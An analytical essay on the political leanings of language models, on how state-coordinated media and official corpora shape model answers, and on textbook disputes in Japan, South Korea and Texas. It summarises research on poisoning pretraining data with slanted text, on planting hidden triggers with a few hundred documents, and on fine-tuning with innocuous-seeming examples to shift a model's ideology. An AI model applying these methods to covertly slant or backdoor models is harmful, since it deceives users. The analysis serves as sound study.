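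Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, found much less variety. Barmettler put 67 questions from Smartvote, a Swiss website that matches voters with candidates, to 66 models from the United States, China, France, Canada and Israel. One question was whether Switzerland should have a national minimum wage. A model could answer yes (100 points), rather yes (75), rather no (25) or no (0). Barmettler then compared the answers with those of 184 members of the lower house of parliament:

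$$\text{Agreement} = 100\left(1 - \frac{\overline{(a_{\text{model}} - a_{\text{party}})^2}}{100^2}\right)$$

Here $a_{\text{model}}$ is the model's score on a question, $a_{\text{party}}$ is a party member's score, and the bar means an average over the questions and the members. Because the formula squares each gap, large gaps lower the result far more than small ones. If the model answers "yes" to every question, the result is about 94 when the members all answer "rather yes" and 0 when they all answer "no".

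The positions of all 66 models fell within a narrow area to the left of parliament's average, and the developer's country made no detectable difference. Agreement among leading models averaged 92.3, compared with 88.6 among politicians in the same party. A user who switched models would usually have found less disagreement on these questions than there was between two politicians from the same party.

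*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) compared ten Chinese and ten American models with thousands of people in both countries on two surveys of moral and social values. All 20 models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people, and asking the questions in Chinese reduced the gap only slightly.

These results probably differ from Buyl's because the researchers asked about different topics. The Chinese government has strong views on Hong Kong activists but no obvious interest in a Swiss minimum wage. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) partly fits this explanation. Every model tested except China's DeepSeek agreed that China fails to respect minority rights. But France's Mistral also sided with the Chinese government on two topics, and it reversed its stance in 11 cases when the researchers reworded the question, so some apparent positions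 are close to accidental.

The choice of models again seems narrow on American party politics. Most models in *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) supported social media posts by Democratic politicians and opposed those by Republicans. Even companies that set out to offer something different have struggled. The social media platform Gab says it built its model Arya on Christian values and conservative principles, yet in the Post's test Arya gave left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but still gave purely left-leaning ones more often. The Decoder suggests that xAI probably trained Grok on the same data as other chatbots, or even on their outputs. If so, companies may be passing on a lean they did not choose, and competition between them will not necessarily remove it.

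Supporters of competition can find a partial reply in Barmettler's second experiment. Nine leading models were asked to answer yes or no to 48 Swiss referendum proposals from 2021 to 2026, using summaries from the official voter booklets. Gemini refused nearly all of them. On the questionnaire, the other eight models had agreed with the left-wing Social Democrats 4 percentage points more than with the Centre party, but on the referendums they agreed with the Centre party 22 points more than with the Social Democrats. A model's lean on abstract questions may therefore be a poor guide to how it responds to a concrete proposal.

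The models also differed more here. GPT-5.4 matched the popular result in 97.9 percent of votes, and Grok did in 60.4 percent. But some of the results may have been in GPT-5.4's training data, and Grok voted no on 45 of the 48 proposals, whether they came from the left or the right. Few people who want a model with a different political outlook want one that rejects nearly every proposal.

A better reply is that a ministry may be biased too. To correct a shared political lean, a government would have to decide where the political centre lies, and the governing party has an interest in the answer. Supporters of this view can oppose official tests for ideology but accept rules that make companies publish their system prompts and bias tests, as OMB's guidance partly does for companies that sell to the federal government. Disclosure would help users find the variety that already exists among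 models, though it would not create more.

### Languages that depend on public bodies

Competing companies also need text to train on. Suppose that nearly everything written or recorded in a language consists of laws, schoolbooks and broadcasts in public archives. Without those archives, no company can offer a good model in that language, let alone several models with different outlooks. If the government keeps out, speakers will have to use a weak model or switch to a larger language, whose text reflects other people's judgements.

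Speakers of different languages can already get different political answers from the same model. Barmettler asked models the referendum questions in German, French, Italian and Romansh, a language that about 60,000 people use regularly. GPT-5.4's answers were consistent across the four languages 98 percent of the time, while Mistral's were consistent only 50 percent of the time.

Buyl and colleagues oppose enforced neutrality, but they acknowledge that their findings may persuade governments to support home-grown models, particularly where people mainly speak languages with little text. Mill made a similar exception for schools, accepting that the state could run them where society could not or would not otherwise provide them.

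Supporters of keeping out have to concede that governments will have some influence through training text. They can still ask the government to release everything it lawfully can instead of a selection, to let anyone use it, and to leave example answers and rankings to others. These limits would reduce officials' influence, but the released text would still mostly describe events as public bodies saw them, with little independent writing to balance it, and archive staff would still have to decide which boxes to scan first.

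## How far official text changes what a model says

The most extensive evidence that official text can change a model's answers concerns state-coordinated media that reaches training sets through the open web. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports six linked studies of such media, mainly Chinese. The findings apply only by analogy to a corpus that a government gives a developer, because the developer uses that corpus knowingly and can repeat it, drop parts of it or save it for fine-tuning.

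### State-coordinated media in open training data

The team began with text that it knew the Chinese state had scripted or selected: 530,694 newspaper articles that followed a script from the central government, and 198,872 items from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought. It compared these with the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open training collection made from Common Crawl. Two documents counted as a match if their five-word sequences had a similarity of at least 0.2, on a scale from 0 (none in common) to 1 (the same sequences in the same proportions). People who read matched pairs generally suspected copying.

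About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 percent, matched state-coordinated articles. That is 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia's web domain. The comparison is a little unfair, because it counts copies of state-coordinated articles on any site but counts Wikipedia's text only on Wikipedia. When the team searched for copies of Wikipedia's text in the same way, the ratio fell to 12.

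Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. Other sites had reproduced the text, so a developer who blocked every known government and news site would still collect most of it. The share was close to the average among documents about soccer or the weather, but it ranged from 3 to 24 percent among those that mentioned political leaders and institutions, and was highest for meetings of the party's Central Committee.

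OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data, so Waight's team looked for traces of it in their models. The team picked the 1,000 twenty-word phrases that best distinguished state-coordinated media from other Chinese text, gave each model the first ten words of each phrase, and checked whether it produced something close to the rest. Five models completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the phrases, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. The wording was therefore probably in their training data. The test does not show whether it affected the opinions the models express.

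The project's website has results from repeating the test on models from 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and *Memorization Evidence* reports higher rates for newer and larger models. Some of the increase may come from two changes to the method that make a match easier to find. The newer models could write up to 256 tokens, compared with 64 for the older ones, and only the newer ones were instructed to continue the text without comment.

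### Adding scripted news to a model

To test whether such text changes a model's answers, the team continued pre-training three separate versions of Llama 2 13B, a 2023 Meta model originally trained on very little Chinese. The first version was trained on scripted news. The second was trained on news that the state controlled but had not scripted, matched to the scripted articles by topic, year and length. The third was trained on ordinary Chinese web pages from CulturaX, with the state-coordinated documents removed. The team saved a copy of each version after every 6,400 documents, up to 64,000, then fine-tuned all the copies in the same way on English instructions.

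The retrained model and the original, which had received only the fine-tuning, were then asked 144 questions about China in Chinese. For each question, GPT-4o chose the answer more favourable to the Chinese government. If the extra text had no effect, GPT-4o would choose the retrained model's answer about half the time. After training on just 6,400 scripted articles, the retrained model's answer was chosen almost 80 percent of the time. The other two kinds of text also made answers more favourable, but by less.

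One of the questions was "Is China an autocracy?" The original model answered that it was, and so did the version trained on 64,000 ordinary web pages. The version trained on unscripted state-controlled news denied it and described the political system as a hybrid. The version trained on scripted news called China a democratic country.

This experiment shows cause and effect, because the versions of the model differed only in their training text. The two kinds of news covered similar topics over the same years under the same censors, so the scripts themselves must account for the difference in their effects.

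It is much less clear how far the result extends to commercial models. The 80 percent win rate measures how often the answers became more favourable, not by how much, so a model that was very slightly more favourable on four questions in five would score the same. The scripted articles were also the last text the model was trained on before fine-tuning, and models tend to retain recent text better than older text. Llama 2 had been trained on little other Chinese text that could offset the articles. The team repeated the experiment with the newer Llama 3.1, but says it does not know how closely its experiments resemble commercial training.

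The scripted articles were in simplified Chinese, but they also changed answers in other languages. The effect was largest in languages that share characters with it, especially traditional Chinese and Japanese, and smaller in Korean. This gives some support to officials in Taiwan who worry about mainland text in foreign models, since training on text in simplified characters can change the views in a model's traditional Chinese answers.

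### The same question in two languages

Nobody outside the companies can retrain their models without the scripted news and compare the results, so Waight and colleagues worked out what effect outsiders could observe. If Chinese state-coordinated text affects a commercial model, the model's answers about China should be more favourable when the question is in Chinese than in English.

Researchers asked GPT-3.5 70 questions about China in both Chinese and English. Nine research assistants then compared each pair of answers, which had been translated into one language to hide which was which. They judged the answer to the question asked in Chinese more favourable 75.3 percent of the time. For questions that did not concern China, the figure was 52.8 percent, close to the 50 percent expected by chance. Using language models as judges, the researchers found the same pattern in four models from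 OpenAI and Anthropic, at rates from 69 percent for Claude Sonnet to 88 percent for the larger Claude Opus.

The pattern also appeared with questions that people had typed into ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites. About half of the political requests to ChatGPT in the team's Chinese sample asked it to write something, such as a school essay or a work document. A slant in the answer could therefore reach other people who read the text without using a chatbot.

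The last study extended the comparison to 37 countries that are each home to at least 70 percent of the speakers of their official language, so a country's own media probably supply much of the text in that language about its politics. Across 4,941 prompts, models gave more favourable answers in the local language, relative to English, where the press was less free. In the countries with the freest press, models answered similarly in both languages or were slightly more critical in the local one. *Cross-National Audit*, another page on the project's website, shows the same relationship in 2026 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. Unlike the original study, it leaves out questions that a model refused in either language, which excludes a third of the questions for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

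All of these comparisons between languages are correlational. People who live under a controlled press may write more cautiously about their government of their own accord, and a model trained on their forum posts would then answer much like one trained on state news. Answers can also differ between languages for reasons that don't involve a government. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models leaned furthest towards the libertarian left in English and gave more centrist or right-leaning answers in languages such as Turkish, Slovenian and Romanian. Its possible explanations include differences in translation and models' uneven ability across languages.

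Waight's team ruled out some of these alternatives. The pattern did not appear when they asked about the United States and China in the languages of the same 37 countries, so it does not come from some languages being more polite about governments in general. It also held when they used Spanish or Chinese instead of English as the comparison language. But no check of this kind can separate the articles that a state scripted from everything else that people write under its influence. The team concludes that state control of the media best explains all six studies together, which seems fair as long as the causal claim rests mainly on the Llama experiment.

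A similar problem affects the correlations that Ceron and colleagues found between training text and models' political stances. These averaged 0.88 across three families of models, although Pythia's was 0.66 and not statistically significant. The three families' pre-training collections shared almost no documents, yet the collections' political stances correlated at 0.96. A model's answers would therefore probably correlate nearly as well with a collection it had never seen, so its match with its own training text is weaker evidence than it seems that the text caused its stances.

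### How 0.3 percent of the text can matter

Suppose a developer includes the 50 billion tokens of the first Chinese Internet Basic Corpus in a pre-training collection of 15 trillion:

$$\frac{50 \text{ billion}}{15{,}000 \text{ billion}} \approx 0.33\%$$

About one token in 300 would come from the corpus. A developer who valued the corpus could repeat it ten times, raising its share to only about 3 percent.

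These figures suggest that the corpus hardly matters, and for most questions that is probably right. But a model does not average everything it has read when it answers a question. It draws mostly on text about the same subject, usually in the same language. Millions of pages about soccer do little to dilute an article about the National People's Congress, China's parliament. The relevant figure is therefore the share of the corpus among texts on the topic:

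$$\text{share on the topic} = \frac{C\,c}{C\,c + W\,w}$$

Here $C$ is the size of the corpus and $c$ is the fraction of it that concerns the topic, while $W$ and $w$ are the same quantities for the rest of the collection. Suppose 2 percent of the corpus (1 billion tokens) concerns the congress, but only 0.004 percent of the other 14.95 trillion tokens (about 0.6 billion) does. The corpus then supplies about 63 percent of the model's training tokens on the subject.

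The two fractions are invented, but the same effect appears in real data from CulturaX. The share of documents that matched state-coordinated media was roughly 15 times as high among those about Central Committee meetings as in the Chinese collection overall.

Waight and colleagues expect an institution to influence models most when it produces a lot of text on a subject, repeats key ideas in consistent wording, and writes in a language that is scarce in training data and spoken mainly in one country. These conditions don't require an authoritarian government. Their small study of official vaccination schedules suggests that public health bodies influence models in much the same way, presumably to most people's benefit.

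By these criteria, a South Korean corpus of court judgments might not change a model's answers about the Gwangju uprising very much, because Koreans have been writing about the uprising for more than 40 years. The 20 million tokens from Taiwan's Hakka council are a much smaller addition, about 0.00013 percent of 15 trillion tokens. But they could easily be a large part of the Hakka prose in a model's training data, and they might determine its answers about Hakka customs.

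Experiments on small models suggest that very little text can change what a model says. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, trained models from scratch on web text containing a small amount of slanted material, such as short passages praising Boeing over Airbus. They then measured how often a model assigned a higher probability to a statement favouring the promoted company than to the same statement with the names swapped. For their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, the average across three pairs of companies was 52.5 percent without the slanted text. It rose to 63.7 percent when slanted text made up 0.001 percent of the tokens and to 71.2 percent at 0.01 percent, but was barely higher at 0.1 percent.

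Graf's team devoted its whole dose to one preference, while an official corpus covers thousands of subjects, so a corpus with 0.33 percent of the tokens would not necessarily have an enormous effect. If one in a thousand of its tokens concerned a particular dispute, that would be 50 million tokens, or 0.00033 percent of the collection, a third of the smallest dose in the experiment. In absolute terms, though, 50 million tokens is about 100 times that dose, since the 1.3-billion-parameter model was trained on only some 52 billion tokens.

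These results don't show whether the share or the quantity of official text matters more. Graf and colleagues cite work by Souly and colleagues in which about 250 documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in a model, regardless of the size of the model or its training set, which suggests that quantity matters more. But a trigger is usually a string that appears nowhere else, so no other text competes with it, whereas a ministry's account of a famous event competes with many other accounts.

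### What 50 examples can do in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can change a model's answers with far less text than pretraining. In 2021, Solaiman and Dennison of OpenAI wrote roughly 80 short texts that set out desired positions on sensitive topics, then fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 on them, a method they called PALMS. Human raters found the resulting answers closer to the intended values. The method worked better on larger models.

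By 2024 several groups had used fine-tuning to give models a chosen political outlook. Chen and colleagues found that training on openly political material also changed answers about other subjects, according to *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, 2026). *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (2025) reports that a political shift needs only two to three dozen examples. In *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models* (2025), fine-tuned models represented a range of ideologies better than the originals did, but had trouble distinguishing neighbouring positions.

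Those projects set out to change a model's politics, while Graham and colleagues tested what happens when the examples look harmless. They had Claude Opus 4 answer 200 economics questions in dry academic prose, once from a free-market standpoint and once from a left-leaning one. The instructions for the free-market answers banned party names, politicians and partisan vocabulary. The team checked that the answers were factually defensible and on topic, and OpenAI's moderation system accepted them. They then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on each set, along with several sets that resembled ordinary office material.

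The researchers asked the resulting models about subjects not covered in the examples, such as criminal justice and the environment. A language model rated each answer on a 100-point scale from left to right.

| Fine-tuning examples | Number | Average shift on other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Free-market economics | 200 | 18.6 points to the right |
| Left-leaning economics | 200 | 16.8 points to the left |
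| Business and finance advice, free-market slant | 62 | 13.5 points to the right |
| Business and finance advice, left-leaning slant | 62 | 13.1 points to the left |
| Workplace advice with a focus on diversity and inclusion | 50 | 15.2 points to the left |

Fifty answers about hiring and performance reviews moved the model's politics almost as far as 200 answers about economics. Graham and colleagues suggest that the model infers what sort of person would write such answers and then answers everything else in that character. Its answers to non-political questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, barely changed.

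Many official texts resemble this material. For example, Taiwan's corpus accepts hotline replies, which are already written as questions and answers. If a developer fine-tuned a model on a few hundred replies from an economics ministry, the model might also answer differently about crime, even if none of the replies mentioned it. Balanced replies would not necessarily prevent this. Graham's team also made a balanced set of economics answers, and training on it moved GPT-4.1 to the right, perhaps partly because the model had started on the left.

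A developer might not notice the change before training. When the team put five of the free-market examples into a prompt instead of fine-tuning the model, its answers on economics changed about as much as they would have with fine-tuning, but its answers on most other subjects hardly changed.

These shifts vary a good deal with the model and the measure. The same free-market examples moved Google's Gemma-3 by only 4 points, and the left-leaning ones by 9. Scores from judge models in three other families largely matched the original ones for GPT-4.1. But on an existing set of survey questions that needs no judge, GPT-4.1's partisan score went only from 0.05 to 0.01 after the free-market training and to 0.07 after the left-leaning training. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary assistant data halved the left-leaning effect and left the free-market effect significant on only two of ten subjects.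 A company would normally mix a few hundred official examples with hundreds of thousands of others, so the effect on a commercial chatbot should be smaller still.

The effects of fine-tuning also seem to carry across languages more easily than those of the scripted news did. *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (2025) used English examples to shift models' opinions to the left or right and found that they shifted almost equally in other Western languages. This could limit what a government achieves by supplying national text for pre-training. A model pre-trained on a French ministry's archive may still express opinions in French that come from English examples a company chose later.

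### Whether later training removes the effect

Graf and colleagues fine-tuned their models after pre-training on general conversations and safety examples that did not contain the slanted passages. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which the model with 1.3 billion parameters preferred the favoured company.

| Slanted text in pre-training | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
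| None | 52.5 | 51.3 |
| 0.001% of tokens | 63.7 | 53.6 |
| 0.01% of tokens | 71.2 | 54.6 |
| 0.1% of tokens | 71.5 | 54.0 |

Fine-tuning removed most of the effect, although it was not designed to. The smallest model in the experiment, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40 percent of the effect of the largest dose, while the two largest models kept less than 15 percent. If that trend continued, a commercial model many times larger would keep almost none of the effect.

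Other evidence suggests that the effects of pre-training can survive fine-tuning. The effect of scripted news on Llama 2 was still strong after fine-tuning, and commercial models give different answers in Chinese and English after far more elaborate training than Graf's team used. *Alignment midtraining for animals* also cites work in which behaviour from pre-training proved hard to erase. The experiments differ in ways that might explain the conflicting results. Llama 2 was trained on the scripted articles immediately before fine-tuning, while Graf's models were trained on the slanted text throughout pre-training. Graf's team also used only 40 short passages for each pair of companies and repeated them many times, and a preference for Boeing may be shallower than a view of a political system learned from thousands of different articles. Until someone tests these differences one at a time,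 the safest reading is that ordinary fine-tuning can weaken what a model learned in pre-training, but that developers should not count on it.

Companies outside China are downloading finished Chinese models on a large scale and retraining them for their own markets, usually without meaning to change the models' politics. The original models' political answers come from fine-tuning and other controls under Chinese regulations as well as from the text they were trained on, so these cases show how well state influence in general survives retraining, whatever its source.

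Ito and Takaguchi (2025), in *Exporting Ideologies via AI?*, measured how often models refused to answer 300 questions in Chinese on subjects such as subversion, separatism and harm to the national image. The questions came from a test set that a Chinese standards institute and Fudan University had published. The researchers tested 17 Chinese models, four models that Japanese companies had built on Alibaba's Qwen, and four of Meta's Llama models, and searched the answers for phrases such as "I cannot answer". The Chinese models refused or hedged 40.7 percent of the time, the Japanese models 11.7 percent and the Llama models 5.8 percent.

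Retraining in Japan seems to have removed about five-sixths of the difference in refusals between Chinese and Western models. That estimate is rough, because it compares four Japanese models with the average of 17 Chinese ones instead of each with the model it came from. It also covers only refusals, so a model that answered every question with a government talking point would score perfectly.

Colville and colleagues examined the answers of models from ten companies, some developed in China and others built elsewhere on Chinese models, and found that none was completely free of information guidance. One model came from Abeja, a Japanese company that had built on Qwen2.5 and received 100 million yen (about $647,000) from Japan's economy ministry to develop new models. When the researchers asked it in Japanese about human rights in Xinjiang, its answers presented Beijing's denials alongside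 the allegations, and one included the sentence "I am inclined to support the official position of the Chinese government." Its answers acknowledged Japan's occupation of a disputed group of islands when the question used only their Japanese name, but called them Chinese territory since ancient times when the researchers added the Chinese name.

NurAI, a Malaysian chatbot for Muslim users, is built on DeepSeek's V3 model. When Colville's team asked about the history of Taiwan as "its own country", it gave a balanced reply in English. When they typed "it's" by mistake, it replied that Taiwan had always been an inalienable part of China. The team takes this as a sign that a model's original training can still affect its answers after a company has adapted it. That is plausible, and it would mean that retraining had hidden the old answers without removing them. But chatbots' answers also vary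 from one attempt to the next, so a different reply to one mistyped question is weak evidence for a general mechanism.

Factors other than training can also affect the answers a user sees. The downloadable version of Kimi-K2-Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot, stayed close to the Chinese government's position on Taiwan's democracy and on religious freedom. On Moonshot's international website, where the model could search the web, it gave balanced answers on both topics, using material from foreign universities and human rights groups. On several other questions, the website began an answer that drew on international sources, then replaced it with a refusal.

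Colville and colleagues call their study qualitative, and their examples are better evidence of what can happen than of how often it happens. They asked each question three times, and whether an answer counted as guidance was a matter of judgement. "None completely free" is also a weak finding, since a single guided answer rules out "completely free". Their results do not show whether a guided answer came from the pre-training text, fine-tuning or both, which a company would need to know to remove the guidance.

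### Tests on a real official corpus

None of these experiments used a corpus that a government had compiled to train AI. Waight's Llama experiment comes closest, but its scripted news is more uniform than the dictionaries, annual reports and oral histories that a ministry would publish. It also used Llama 2, which is more than three years old.

A better experiment would train two copies of a current model, one with the official corpus mixed into its pre-training data in a realistic proportion, and the other with the same amount of independent text on the same subjects. Researchers would then fine-tune both copies identically and ask people who didn't know which was which to compare their answers on disputed and undisputed questions. The main obstacle is cost, which led Waight and colleagues to rule out training many models from scratch. Adding the corpus to a nearly finished model would be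 cheaper, but the official text would again have the advantage of coming last.

Taiwan's corpus would be a good candidate for testing how official text changes what a model says, because it is open to applicants and small enough for a university to handle. So much of the text comes from the environment ministry that training a model on it might add to the model's knowledge of the environment without changing the political views it expresses.

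All the training experiments here added text, whereas China's draft standard calls for companies to remove it. Removing text might make a model more favourable to the government or only make it vague, and adding scripted news to Llama cannot show which. To find out, researchers would have to train one model on a company's full collection and another on the screened version, but only the companies have the deleted posts.

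## How textbook disputes have been decided

Experiments that show how official text affects a model cannot settle who should choose that text, a question schools have faced for much longer. Japan's government began screening textbooks in 1886, and from 1904 until after the Second World War it wrote the main primary-school books itself. Because pupils cannot replace an assigned textbook with another, parents, historians and opposition parties have fought over single sentences, in one case for 32 years.

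### Gutmann's two limits on majorities

The political theorist Amy Gutmann argued for shared authority over schools in *Democratic Education* (1987). Gutmann begins with three simpler answers to who should control schools, which Sherry (1988) summarises in *Republican Citizenship in a Democratic Society*, a review of the book. In the "family state", an idea from Plato, the government knows what a good life is and teaches every child to want it. In the "state of families", which Gutmann traces to John Locke, parents decide. In the "state of individuals", which draws on Mill, professional educators run the schools and try to give children the widest choice of lives without favouring any.

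Gutmann thinks each answer gives one group too much authority. Even a government that knew the best way to live would wrong citizens by imposing it on them without persuading them. Some parents, such as committed racists, will not teach their children to reason about politics with people unlike themselves. Educators who cared only about keeping children's options open would neglect moral character, which most people also want schools to develop.

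Gutmann would therefore divide the authority. The national legislature would set minimum standards, state and local governments would add to them, and teachers would stop majorities from using schools simply to teach their own beliefs. Gutmann accepts that voters would sometimes choose badly, because self-government has value apart from its results. Hauptli (2026), in *Gutmann On How Our Democratic Society Should Make Decisions About Education*, quotes a second reason, that public debate draws on the concerns of many communities, which "unaccountable educational experts" would miss.

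Majorities still face two limits, which Gutmann restated in *Democracy & Democratic Education* (1993). Non-repression forbids the state, or any group within it, from using education to restrict rational deliberation about different ways of life and kinds of society. It also requires schools to teach children how to deliberate, so lessons in truthfulness, toleration and mutual respect are allowed. Non-discrimination forbids excluding any child from an education good enough for taking part in democratic politics.

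Suppose an elected school board removes a history book because it describes soldiers shooting demonstrators. The removal breaks the first limit even if every voter supports it, because it keeps pupils from judging what the soldiers did. If the board leaves the book in academic schools but gives vocational pupils a version without the shooting, it breaks the second limit as well. Choosing between two honest histories breaks neither limit, so the board can still make most of its usual decisions.

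Gutmann would rather improve the procedure for banning and approving books than overrule its results. *Supplement for the Fifth Class* (Hauptli, 2026) quotes her view that changing how people decide may be the most effective protection against repression, and that adults would learn something by taking part.

*Civic Education and Liberal Legitimacy* (Brighouse 1998) argues that a liberal government needs the free consent of its citizens. If the government put a "loyalty drug" in the water supply, everyone might support it, but their support would not be free consent. A government that teaches children to believe in its institutions before they can judge them has also helped to produce the consent it relies on. Critics of official influence on chatbots make much the same point about elections.

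Gutmann's defenders can answer that pupils who learn to think critically can later reject what they learned, and that some values have to come first because a small child cannot evaluate arguments about bigotry. Brighouse accepts the point about small children, but he reads Gutmann's curriculum as giving pupils the ability to question democratic values without encouraging them to do it. He would allow civic education only if it directs pupils' criticism at the values it teaches. Gutmann could probably adopt this condition without giving up much else, although somebody would still have to write a good case against the official view.

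Merry (2018), in *Can schools teach citizenship?*, doubts that real schools keep to either limit, because they often treat dissent as misbehaviour and teach a cleaned-up national history. The cases below partly support this.

### Ienaga and Japan's education ministry

Since World War II, private publishers have written Japan's textbooks and the education ministry has approved them. Saburo Ienaga, a historian at Tokyo University of Education, had been publishing a high school history of Japan since 1952. The ministry rejected a revised version in 1963 and approved it only conditionally in 1964. Ienaga sued in 1965 and later brought two more lawsuits. The last ended in August 1997, according to the American Historical Association (1997).

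Judges disagreed for most of that time. In 1970 a Tokyo court found that the screening was in effect censorship, but the Supreme Court overturned that ruling in 1982, according to the American Historical Association. Ienaga partly won the first lawsuit in 1974, then lost on appeal in 1986 and again in the Supreme Court in 1993 (*Ienaga Textbook Screening Lawsuits, 1965-1997*).

In the early 1980s, a publisher submitted a draft for screening, and the minister consulted an advisory council, which measured it against written standards. The standards had three basic requirements, including fair treatment of politics and religion, and eight others, divided into 41 items, that covered matters such as errors and one-sided views. The minister could then reject the book or attach two kinds of comment. The publisher had to act on an "opinion for amendment" to get approval but could decline an "opinion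 for improvement".

The Supreme Court of Japan's *Judgment upon the case concerning constitutionality of screening of textbooks* (1993) explains why the judges allowed textbook screening. The constitution does not say who decides what children learn. Parents have some freedom at home and teachers have some in class, and the state may decide the rest as far as necessary, though it should interfere as little as possible. It may not force false knowledge or one-sided ideas on children. Pupils cannot yet criticise what they read and have little choice of school, so the judges thought the state had good reason to insist on accurate and neutral books. They also held that screening was not censorship, because an author could sell a rejected manuscript in ordinary bookshops, as Ienaga had done under a title saying that the book had failed the screening.

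The passage that decided the last lawsuit concerned Unit 731, an army unit that experimented on prisoners in China while developing biological weapons. In 1983 the ministry ordered Ienaga to delete it, saying the subject was premature for a textbook because no reliable academic study existed yet. The Supreme Court of Japan's *Judgment concerning whether or not a Minister of Education's opinions for improvement* (1997) applied a test from the 1993 case, under which the minister has discretion but acts illegally if the decision rests on an "error which cannot be overlooked" about the state of scholarship at the time. Many works on Unit 731 had appeared by 1983, and no generally known school of historians denied that it had existed. Ienaga won this point by three votes to two.

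Ienaga won only 400,000 yen (about £2,100 at the time). The Independent reported that judges had already found in 1993 that the ministry was wrong about the Nanking massacre and about rapes by Japanese soldiers, but that Ienaga had failed to have textbook screening itself declared unconstitutional. Many of the ministry's other changes stood. The court also held that advice from the ministry, even bad advice, is normally lawful unless the ministry in practice forces an author or publisher to take it. A publisher that has spent years on a book may find it hard to tell advice from compulsion.

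Still, judges can apply the test by checking what historians had published and whether the ministry described it correctly, without deciding what happened in Manchuria or which history is best for teenagers. But the test protects a passage less well when historians disagree, because a ministry can then pick a side without misdescribing the scholarship.

Under standards the ministry revised in January 2014, publishers must give the government's view sufficient weight, according to *The Abe Government and the 2014 Screening of Japanese Junior High School History Textbooks*. In the first round under the new rule, the ministry initially rejected a book by a small publisher, Manabisha, partly over its statements about "comfort women", the women whom the Japanese military subjected to sexual slavery. By 2025, every geography, history and civics textbook that passed the high school screening covered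 the disputed islands of the Northern Territories and Takeshima (*Most Japanese High School Textbooks to Include QR Codes*). The 1997 test gives authors little help against this rule, because the ministry can require its own view to appear without making any claim about what historians think.

South Korea, which controls Takeshima and calls it Dokdo, regularly objects to the results. Its education ministry denounced the latest approvals on 24 March 2026 as containing "historical distortions", according to China Daily's *Japan's distortions denounced* (2026). Koreans have an interest in how Japanese pupils learn about the war, but Japan's procedure gives them no part in the decision.

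### One history book for South Korea

In October 2015, South Korean President Park Geun-hye's government announced that a single state textbook would replace the history books of eight private publishers from 2017. The education ministry wanted to correct what it considered mostly left-leaning content, according to HeraldK's *Gov’t announces state control over history textbooks*. The government made the change by administrative measure, without a vote in parliament. Rufina Park points out in *South Korea Nationalizes History Textbooks* that the country had last imposed a single state history book in the 1970s, under the president's father, the military ruler Park Chung-hee.

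One contested passage in the state textbook dated the founding of the Republic of Korea to 1948. Earlier books had dated only the founding of its government to that year. South Korea's constitution traces the republic to a provisional government that exiles formed in 1919, so critics thought the new wording slighted people who had resisted Japanese rule. They also expected the book to give a flattering account of the president's father.

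Many scholars condemned the plan when the government made it official on 3 November 2015, according to Korea Exposé's *South Korea's History Textbook Whitewash*. All the major daily newspapers also opposed it, which Sino-NK's *History and the State* (2017) calls rare in such a polarised press. The ministry then let each school choose whether to use the government's textbook. Three private schools in a conservative province volunteered, and parents and students got two to drop the book (Korea Exposé's *Only High School Using Park Geun-hye’s History Textbook Faces Rough Year*). Parents sued over the third, which temporarily lost permission to use the book.

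Reports differ on how many schools chose the state-issued textbooks. History News Network's *South Korea’s New Leader Abolishes State-Issued History Textbooks* gives a figure of one school out of about 5,500, while CGTN (2017) carried an agency report that some 80 schools had said they would take the books. Most of the 80 probably wanted them as extra reading. By either count, fewer than 2 percent of schools were interested.

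Park lost office in a corruption scandal, and her successor, Moon Jae-in, scrapped the textbooks in May 2017, two days after taking office. Moon's office called them "outdated and one-sided", the South China Morning Post (2017) reported. The scandal must have made the textbooks less popular, so the episode doesn't prove that a single text always fails. But schools had rejected them before Moon gave the order. The order also didn't settle who has the right to decide, since Moon ended the policy by presidential instruction, just as Park had started it.

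### The Texas board

In Texas, voters elect the 15 members of the State Board of Education, who set standards for what pupils must learn. Publishers and the state's education agency then write material to fit those standards. The board took a year to rewrite the social studies standards.

The board first chose a framework in September 2025, by a vote of 8–7. It gives more time to Texas and the United States and less to world history and cultures. Two Republicans joined the Democrats in voting against it, and the result reversed a preliminary vote two days earlier, according to The Texas Tribune (2025). In January 2026 the board voted 8–5 for a list of core ideas from which working groups would draft the standards (FOX 4's *Despite public pushback, Texas social studies overhaul moves to next phase* (2026)). On 26 June, after public hearings, it adopted the standards for grades up to 8, along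 with a compulsory reading list that includes excerpts from the Old and New Testaments. Both take effect in 2030–31, according to Schwartz's *Why Texas’ Fight Over Social Studies Standards Has National Consequences* (2026).

The board said the change would move history teaching to chronological order and help pupils think critically about the past (Texas State Board of Education, 2026). Opponents focused more on particular lines. Courier Texas' *Texas students will learn about the 'negative effects' of divorce* (2026) lists the teaching on divorce, a reduction in lessons on slavery, and an emphasis on the evangelist Billy Graham's part in fighting communism.

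The board postponed the high school courses, then approved four of them on 4 September: US history, US government, world history and world geography (Cave, 2026, *SBOE gives final approval to controversial social studies standards*). Dozens of people had signed up to speak. Most opposed the revision, and many Muslim speakers criticised its wording on Islam, but the board made only small changes (FOX 4, *Texas education board approves controversial school curriculum changes*).

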